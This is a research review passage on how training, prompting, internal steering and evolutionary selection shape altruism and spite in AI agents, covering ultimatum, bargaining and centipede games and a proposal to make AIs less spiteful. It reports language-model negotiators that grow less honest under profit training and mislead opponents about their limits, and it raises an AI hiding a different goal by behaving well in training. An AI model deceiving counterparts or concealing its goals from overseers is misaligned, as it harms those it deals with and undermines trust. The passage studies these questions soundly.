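How much GPT-4o and o1 cooperated depended on which models they played with. In ten-round public goods games, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, GPT-4o cooperated less over time and o1 cooperated more. The o1 players earned more than their GPT-4o partners by contributing less, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

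Results from later models do not consistently link reasoning to selfishness. In Polachek and colleagues' ultimatum game, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before answering, made much higher offers than the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, o3-mini punished more often than people did.

### Rewarding a good deal

Reinforcement learning can reward bargaining success directly. In an early example, *Altruism and Selfishness in Believable Game Agents* (Daylamani-Zad and Angelides, 2021), neural networks played dictator games, dividing tokens under 11 budgets that varied how much a token was worth to each player. The training rewarded one network for keeping everything. It rewarded another for giving everything away when a token was worth more to the recipient than to itself, and for keeping everything when it was worth less. A player with a linear weight of 1 on the recipient's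 payoff behaves the same way. A third network had to equalise the two payoffs.

All three networks learnt to behave as intended. Because the rewards scored the choices themselves, the experiment shows that designers can train networks to follow a pattern of giving, but it does not show that regard for others can arise from playing for money. The researchers also put the networks into a video game in which a partner shares energy for a shield. Thirty students rated the equal sharer the most believable character, at 4.5 out of 5, and the selfish one the least, at 3.84.

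Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, on bargaining profit alone. A buyer and a seller exchange messages and name prices at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. For example, if the seller could sell a bag of rice elsewhere for $1 and the buyer would have to pay $2 elsewhere, any price in between benefits both, and $1.50 splits the $1 surplus equally. The reward was the trained agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal.

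When only the buyer was learning, the average price fell by about 45% of the surplus under the conditions used in training. When only the seller was learning, it rose by 35% or 47%, depending on the learning algorithm. With the 47% rise, the average price was above the most the buyer should have paid, so the untrained buyer lost money.

Another language model, GPT-5.2, rated honesty from 0 to 4. Training lowered the rating by 0.35 points for the buyer and by up to 0.72 for the seller. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that training for profit produces deception even when nobody rewards it specifically. But a score of 4 requires an agent to be helpful against its own interest, so an agent that became less generous could lose points without telling more lies. In one example, the messages remained bland pleasantries after training, while the price offers became much more aggressive.

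An agent that gets a better price after training may have learned to bargain rather than come to care less about its opponent. The two sides divide a fixed surplus, so an altruist that values each unit of its opponent's payoff half as much as its own still wants a better price, just as it would keep everything in the usual dictator game. Only an agent with strong guilt about getting more than its opponent would stop at an equal split, and training might have weakened that guilt. Researchers could separate a gain in skill from a change in preference by giving the agent simple dictator choices before and after training, with different prices of giving. If its gifts stayed the same while its bargaining profits rose, it would have gained skill without a measurable change in preference.

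The trained agents' bargaining skill was limited. The researchers also trained a single model to play both roles against itself. The resulting agents favoured the seller and closed fewer deals than untrained agents, which in some conditions reduced the two sides' total earnings by up to 14% of the surplus. The failed deals are not evidence of spite, because the agents also lost their own reward. The researchers ranked each attempt only against other attempts by the same agent. Rewarding an agent for earning more than its opponent, which they did not do, would more plausibly lead to spite.

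Without training, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B each earned about half the available surplus on average when playing against copies of themselves. When only one side knew both parties' limits, the uninformed side usually got the better deal. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, an informed seller received 29% of the surplus and the uninformed buyer 70%. Generosity probably doesn't explain this, because the informed agents often misled their opponents about their own limits. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the uninformed agents made ambitious opening offers and the informed ones conceded. Training could therefore improve an agent's results just by teaching it not to concede.

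### Changing behaviour without training

Training changes a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it processes every prompt. A prompt or an intervention in the model's internal calculations affects it only while someone applies it. Lu and colleagues first tried prompts that described GPT-4o as either self-interested or moral. It cooperated a lot under both and responded little to the payoffs. Richer instructions can have a larger effect, as the SVO profiles did in the centipede game.

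Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, compared prompts with changes to the model's internals in an ultimatum game. Llama 3.3 70B played the responder, who was offered 10 to 100 of 100 tokens. Without intervention, it began to accept offers above about 30 tokens. When the prompt described it as altruistic, it accepted even 10.

The researchers changed the model's calculations in two ways. First, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the model's internal numbers into thousands of features that people can label. They found a feature related to altruism and increased its strength. Second, they used a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict from the internal numbers whether the model will accept or reject an offer. They then added or subtracted the direction the probe found, much as Cook and colleagues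 did with control vectors.

Adjusting the strength of the probe's direction moved the lowest acceptable offer to chosen targets between 30 and 60 tokens. Changing how many of six worked examples in the prompt accepted the offer also moved the threshold, between about 10 and 40 tokens. Internal steering had a clearer advantage in a gambling task, where the same kind of prompt barely changed the model's willingness to take risks.

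Fan and colleagues trained the probe by labelling acceptances as high altruism and rejections as low altruism. But a selfish responder also accepts every positive offer, so the probe cannot distinguish altruism from selfishness. At the upper end of its range, the steered model rejected offers of more than half the pie. Envy never produces such rejections, and a linear weight on the other player's payoff would have to be below −1 to produce them. The probe may have found only a direction for saying yes or no. Applying the same steering in a dictator game would test this, because the amount the model gives should change if steering alters its regard for others, but not if it alters only its readiness to accept.

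## When selection favours altruism or spite

Selection changes the mix of agents in a population by copying those that earn more, whereas training adjusts one model. A willingness to give money away or to pay to hurt someone can survive selection if other players notice it and change what they do. Otherwise it seems bound to die out, because agents with it earn less.

### The indirect evolutionary approach

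Economists study such cases with the indirect evolutionary approach. Each agent has its own utility function and picks the move that maximises it, but the number of copies it leaves depends only on its material payoff. Selection therefore acts on an agent's preferences through their effects on its own behaviour and that of its opponents.

In an ultimatum game with a pie of 1, a responder who puts a weight b of −0.5 on the proposer's payoff rejects any offer below 0.5/1.5, or one third, by the formula given earlier. If a selfish proposer can see her weight, he offers her one third and she accepts. He would offer a selfish responder next to nothing, so her spite raises her payoff without her having to reject anything.

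Suppose agents play both roles equally often and always see each other's weights. Two selfish agents average half a pie per game, because each gets almost everything as proposer and almost nothing as responder. A spiteful newcomer among them gets almost everything as proposer and one third as responder, which averages two thirds, so spite spreads. Once everyone is spiteful, each agent gets two thirds as proposer and one third as responder, which averages one half, the same as when everyone was selfish. A selfish newcomer would now average only one third, so selfishness would not spread back. Envy would do equally well, since a responder with α = 1 has the same threshold of one third.

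If proposers cannot see the weights, they must make the same offer to everyone. When fewer than a third of responders are spiteful, a selfish proposer earns most by offering almost nothing, which selfish responders accept and spiteful ones reject. When more than a third are spiteful, he offers everyone one third, and selfish responders benefit from the threat of rejection even though they would accept less. In both cases, a spiteful responder earns no more than a selfish one, and she earns less whenever she receives a low offer, even one made by mistake.

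Spiteful responders can still earn more than selfish ones if proposers sometimes recognise them. Suppose that the smallest possible offer is 5% of the pie and that spiteful responders are rare. If proposers recognise a spiteful responder with probability p, she earns p/3 of the pie on average. A selfish responder earns 0.05, so the spiteful responder earns more when p is above 0.15.

### Substitutes and complements

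Selection can also favour altruism. Bester and Güth (1994) found in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* that the outcome depends on whether the players' actions are strategic substitutes or complements. Actions are substitutes when one player doing more reduces what the other gains by doing more, as when two firms supply the same market. They are complements when one player's effort makes the other's more worthwhile, as in a joint project.

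DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, use a game that covers both cases. Each player chooses an action, a, and receives

a × (κ × other's action + m − a)

where m is a positive constant and κ measures how each player's action affects the other's payoff. Players know each other's weights and play the equilibrium that follows from them. According to DiGiovanni and colleagues, Possajennikov proved in 2000 that only one linear weight is then evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few agents with any other weight cannot invade:

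b = κ/(2 − κ)

The weight has the same sign as κ. The table shows payoffs for two values of κ, with m set to 1.

| | Rival firms (κ = −1) | Project partners (κ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable weight b | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| Two selfish players | 0.111 each | 0.444 each |
| Player with the stable weight against a selfish player | 0.120 against 0.090 | 0.446 against 0.465 |
| Two players with the stable weight | 0.094 each | 0.469 each |

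A spiteful firm produces more to cut its rival's profit. The rival expects this and produces less, leaving more of the market to the spiteful firm. In the joint project, an altruist works harder, and her partner responds by working harder too. The selfish partner earns more than the altruist, but altruism still spreads. While altruists are rare, most selfish players are paired with each other and earn 0.444, slightly less than an altruist's 0.446. Everyone ends up with a higher payoff under altruism and a lower one under spite.

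These results require players to know something about each other's preferences. DiGiovanni and colleagues cite proofs by Ok and Vega-Redondo and by Ely and Yilankaya that without this knowledge, selection does not lead away from the ordinary selfish equilibrium. In their own model, DiGiovanni and colleagues assume full knowledge, partly because players who meet repeatedly can learn each other's preferences, but they acknowledge that players often have reason to send false signals.

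The results also depend on which strategies the model allows. A firm that ignored preferences and always produced 0.5 would earn 0.125 against a selfish rival, which is more than the spiteful firm's 0.120. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that once agents can commit to fixed actions, a utility function with the weight κ/(2 − κ) is no longer the only stable strategy.

In 2007, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya allowed every possible utility function and proved that a stable strategy then has to be efficient, because otherwise mutants could invade with a "secret handshake". In a population of spiteful firms, such mutants would produce 0.375 against the spiteful firms, as those firms do, but only 0.25 against one another, so they would earn 0.125 from each other instead of 0.094. These mutants do not threaten visibly spiteful players in the ultimatum game, because those players never waste any of the pie.

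DiGiovanni and colleagues defend the original result by adding a penalty for complicated strategies. In a single game, this penalty favours a fixed action, the one selfish players would choose in equilibrium. But an agent that plays many games would need a separate action for each, while one utility function covers them all. In numerical experiments, a large enough penalty for each game-specific setting restored altruistic and spiteful preferences. The penalty also stops secret-handshake mutants from spreading, because treating their own kind differently requires a more complicated strategy.

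### Could machine learning select for spite?

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* applies this reasoning to AI systems. The Center studies the risk of destructive conflict between advanced AIs. DiGiovanni and colleagues belong to it, so this paper is not independent of their work. The paper defines spite as any intrinsic wish, at least under some conditions, to frustrate others' preferences. This includes vengefulness and hostility towards particular groups, which the strict definition used so far leaves out.

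Spite is a concern because it makes agents less averse to conflict. An agent with b = −0.5 values an equal split of a pie at 0.25 instead of 0.5, so it has half as much to lose if negotiations fail. The Center also expects preferences to last longer than other features of an agent's behaviour, because agents generally try to preserve their own goals.

The paper proposes four ways training could produce spite. In one, shown in the worked example, a spiteful agent gets better terms because others believe it will accept large losses in a conflict.

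Scoring agents by relative performance can also favour spite. An agent that has to finish ahead of its opponent benefits directly from lowering the opponent's score. If its reward in the ultimatum game is its lead over the proposer, accepting a share s is worth 2s − 1 and rejecting it is worth zero, so it should learn to reject every offer below half. The opponent does not need to know this for spite to be favoured. But the pressure is much weaker with many opponents. If the reward is the agent's own payoff minus the average payoff of 99 others, the implied weight on each opponent's payoff is about −0.01, and the agent should reject only offers below 1%.

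Agents could also learn spite from people if the human examples they are trained on include retaliation that doesn't benefit the retaliator. The Center notes that human negotiators often overestimate how much their interests conflict, which could add to the problem.

Finally, a habit that was useful in training could generalise badly. For example, agents might learn to cooperate because each would punish a single defection for ever. If nobody defects, the punishment never happens, so training cannot correct its severity.

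The proposed remedies follow from these mechanisms. Developers could:

- score agents by their own results instead of their rank, or give them some reward for benefiting others
- replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, and remove games with strategic substitutes
- tell human demonstrators how to behave towards other players, and filter spiteful examples out of the data
- search for situations that provoke conflict and penalise spiteful behaviour in them

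Developers would first need a way to distinguish spite from useful deterrence, because the Center wants AI systems to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour. They would also need to show that the changes do not make their systems less capable.

The Center on Long-Term Risk is not confident that any of these remedies would work. They matter most if developers fail to give an AI the goals they intended, and in that case developers may not be able to control how spiteful it is either. If early habits in training shape an AI's final goals, developers have to predict which habits will form and what goals they will lead to. If only the final training objective matters, the remedies work only if the AI pursues roughly what that objective rewards, rather than hiding a different goal by behaving well during training.

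The remedies could also backfire. In the worked example, the offers a responder receives fall from one third to almost nothing when she visibly loses her spite. An AI with good goals might similarly get worse deals from hostile AIs if they saw it as less spiteful. The Center expects this effect to be small, because other agents may not know what determines an AI's preferences or may already have committed to a course of action. It judges reducing spite only "moderately more likely" to help than to harm. But if other agents cannot see an AI's preferences, spite has no value as a commitment. The case for removing spite is therefore stronger when it comes from relative scoring, imitation or poor generalisation, since these can produce spite whether or not other agents can see it.

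A common objection is that agents don't compete with one another in ordinary language-model training. Text prediction has no opponent, and although training on human ratings compares answers, neither answer can lower the other's score. This weakens the arguments from commitment and relative performance, but not the argument from imitation, because human writing contains many examples of revenge. The objection would also be weaker if developers trained more models by having them bargain or play other games against each other, as some researchers already do.

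### Prejudice and spite in the ultimatum game

Evolutionary simulations do have competing agents, though they are far simpler than language models. In *Prejudice driven spite*, Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025) simulated populations of 10, 20 and 100 players who take both roles in the ultimatum game. Each player has a standard offer and a minimum demand, each of which is either 0.1 or 0.5. They call a player spiteful if it offers 0.1 and demands 0.5.

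Players are also either prejudiced or unprejudiced, which makes eight strategies in all. A prejudiced player favours other prejudiced players, raising a low offer and reducing a high demand by an amount e. It treats unprejudiced players worse. At each step, one player reproduces and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. Players who earn more are more likely to reproduce. One offspring in 20 switches to a different strategy.

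With 100 players and strong selection, spite was rare when e was below 0.2. Above that value, about half the population was spiteful and almost everyone was prejudiced. With very weak selection, about a quarter of the players were spiteful, as expected by chance alone, because two of the eight strategies are spiteful.

The payoffs explain the sudden jump. When two prejudiced, spiteful players meet, each offers 0.1 + e and demands 0.5 − e, so they reach a deal only if e is at least 0.2. If e is smaller, they reject each other's offers and earn nothing. Once e reaches 0.2, they always share the whole pie, and they earn exactly as much from other prejudiced players as they would if their standard demand were 0.1. This equality probably explains why spite levels off at about half the population.

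The successful players give up almost nothing, so they are not spiteful in the strict sense. They trade with one another and offer outsiders poor terms. Patra and colleagues also report, without presenting the results, that spite did not rise sharply when prejudiced players were hostile to outsiders but did not favour their own kind. This makes sense, because two spiteful players would then have kept rejecting each other.

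### Fair AI agents in a mixed population

In the worked example, a responder gains from her own threat. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether strict responders can change how everyone else behaves. The study simulates 100 human proposers and 100 human responders, who copy more successful players in the same role. Offers and minimum demands are again 0.1 or 0.5. The study then adds AI agents that follow a fixed rule.

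Strict AI responders, which reject any offer below half, were more effective at making humans fair than AI proposers that always offer half. When selection was weak, a single strict responder was enough to make both human groups fair. When selection was very strong, about 58 were needed, and fair AI proposers had no effect at any number. Strict responders work by making low offers fail. A fair AI proposer does not change what a human proposer earns from a low offer, and it gives human responders no reason to demand more.

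A third kind of AI agent offers half to responders who demand it and 0.1 to everyone else. Song and colleagues found that about eight of these agents were enough under very strong selection. These agents reward responders for being strict, as the proposers who could see spite did in the worked example. The simulation assumes that the agents always know what a responder will accept.

The payoffs support the ranking of the three designs, but the exact numbers are doubtful. With 58 strict AI responders and 100 undemanding people, a low offer succeeds 63% of the time and earns 0.57 on average, while a fair offer earns 0.50. Fair offers earn more only with more than 80 strict AI responders. By a similar calculation, people who receive only low offers from other people gain by becoming strict only if there are more than 25 AI proposers of the third kind.

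Across many combinations of payoffs and selection strengths, both human groups became almost completely fair in about 88% of cases with the unconditional AI agents and 50% with the third kind. These percentages are not directly comparable because the first set of simulations varied the numbers of both AI proposers and AI responders, while the second varied only the number of AI proposers.

The simulation never removes an AI agent for earning too little, so it shows how strict responders affect a population but not whether selection would preserve them. The "people" in the model copy whoever earns more. Song and colleagues leave agents that learn, including language models, to future work.

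### Optimism in the centipede game

Selection can also produce generous-looking play without any regard for others. In the centipede model by Saponara and colleagues, 100 players tend to copy others who earn more. The population includes the players already described, who either lean towards later moves or ignore their opponents. Others lean towards earlier moves, make random mistakes or follow backward induction without error.

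At the 6% error rate that fits McKelvey and Palfrey's data, players who leaned towards later moves made up more than 60% of the population under strong selection. A second set of human data gave a rate of about 19%, and at that rate these players took over the whole population. Backward induction practically disappeared at both rates, although it had eventually prevailed under strong selection in an earlier model by Rand and Nowak, where players did not make such mistakes.

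The length of the game mattered because the pile doubles at every step. With four moves, the direction of a player's mistakes made almost no difference. With six, the optimists made up more than half the population when the error rate was between 11% and 20%, and with eight, the range widened to 5% to 20%. When errors became too common, reasoning no longer gave players an advantage, and players who ignored their opponents spread instead.

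At the 19% error rate, the model also had a stable mixture in which 60% of players were optimists who reasoned one step ahead and 40% did not reason about their opponents. An observer who fitted Levine's types to this population might classify many players as altruists, although none puts any weight on another player's payoff. AI agents trained on long games with growing payoffs could be mistaken for altruists in the same way.

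### Regard that depends on the other player

Hidden preferences are less of an obstacle when players meet repeatedly, because they can infer each other's preferences from past choices. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, published in 2025, built an agent that does this. Its utility is

U = own payoff + (probability that the other player is the same type) × (other's payoff)

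With several other players, the formula adds one such term for each. The effective weight on another player's payoff therefore ranges from 0 to 1 and changes as the agent learns. Levine's λ also makes regard depend on the opponent, but his formula allows negative weights.

The agent starts with a 50% probability that the other player is its own type, and divides the rest between selfish players and altruists who value everyone's payoff equally. Suppose it can pay 1 to give the other player 3. It does so whenever this probability is above one third, so it gives at the start. If the other player then gives in return, the probability rises to about two thirds, and most of the rest is on the other player being an altruist. If the other player keeps the money, the probability falls below 5% and the agent stops giving. When judging a refusal, the agent also considers what the other player believed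 at the time, so it does not mistake justified retaliation for selfishness.

In the main simulations, populations of ten agents played randomly generated games in which one player could give up some of its own payoff to help others. No two games had the same payoffs, so the agents could not rely on a fixed rule for one game. When a pair played only one or two games together, selfish players did best. With three or more games, the Bayesian agents were the most common type. When pairs played nine games, the Bayesian agents beat the selfish players as long as fewer than about 30% of actions were mistakes.

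They also succeeded when no pair met twice, if enough players could watch what others did. This success was more fragile. If players misperceived 7.5% or more of the actions they saw, the selfish type won, because players no longer agreed about who deserved help.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also tested the agents in repeated prisoner's dilemmas against well-known fixed rules such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. The Bayesian agents were the most common type at nearly every setting, and they made cooperation possible in shorter games and at higher error rates.

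Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that a player cannot fake this kind of cooperation without adopting it. That may be too strong, because the selfish players in their simulations choose the highest payoff in the current game and do not plan ahead. A selfish player who did plan could cooperate until the final game and then stop, much as a selfish centipede player may pretend to be an altruist. The simulations also leave out costly punishment, so spite could not evolve. The researchers suggest adding it by reversing the sign on the other player's payoff. The agents did not play ultimatum or centipede games.

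### From simulated populations to trained models

None of these simulations trains a neural network. Their agents copy whole strategies from one another, while training changes a language model's weights in small steps and may alter many behaviours at once. The logic of selection applies more directly after training. If customers choose between negotiating agents by how much money the agents bring in, the successful agents will become more common, and so will whatever preferences they have.

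An AI agent's preferences could be easier to observe than a person's. Anyone with access to a model can learn its rejection threshold quite precisely by offering it thousands of splits before negotiating with another copy. By the reasoning in the worked example, a reputation for rejecting low offers would then benefit an AI more than it would benefit a stranger in a laboratory. But a threshold that depends on the prompt's wording is a poor commitment, and the owner can change the prompt after the tests.

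Researchers could test this part of the argument without training any models. They could truthfully tell a proposer model that a particular responder rejects offers below one third, then compare its offers to that responder with its offers to one it has been told nothing about. If the proposer offered the first responder no more than the second, visible spite would bring no advantage against that model.

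To test the claim about relative performance, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same bargaining game, rewarding one for its own payoff and the other for its lead over the opponent. Both copies would then play the money-burning game proposed earlier. If only the copy rewarded for its lead paid to destroy the stranger's money, relative scoring would have produced a preference that persists without the reward. If neither copy paid, the one rewarded for its lead would probably have learnt only a tactic for the bargaining game.
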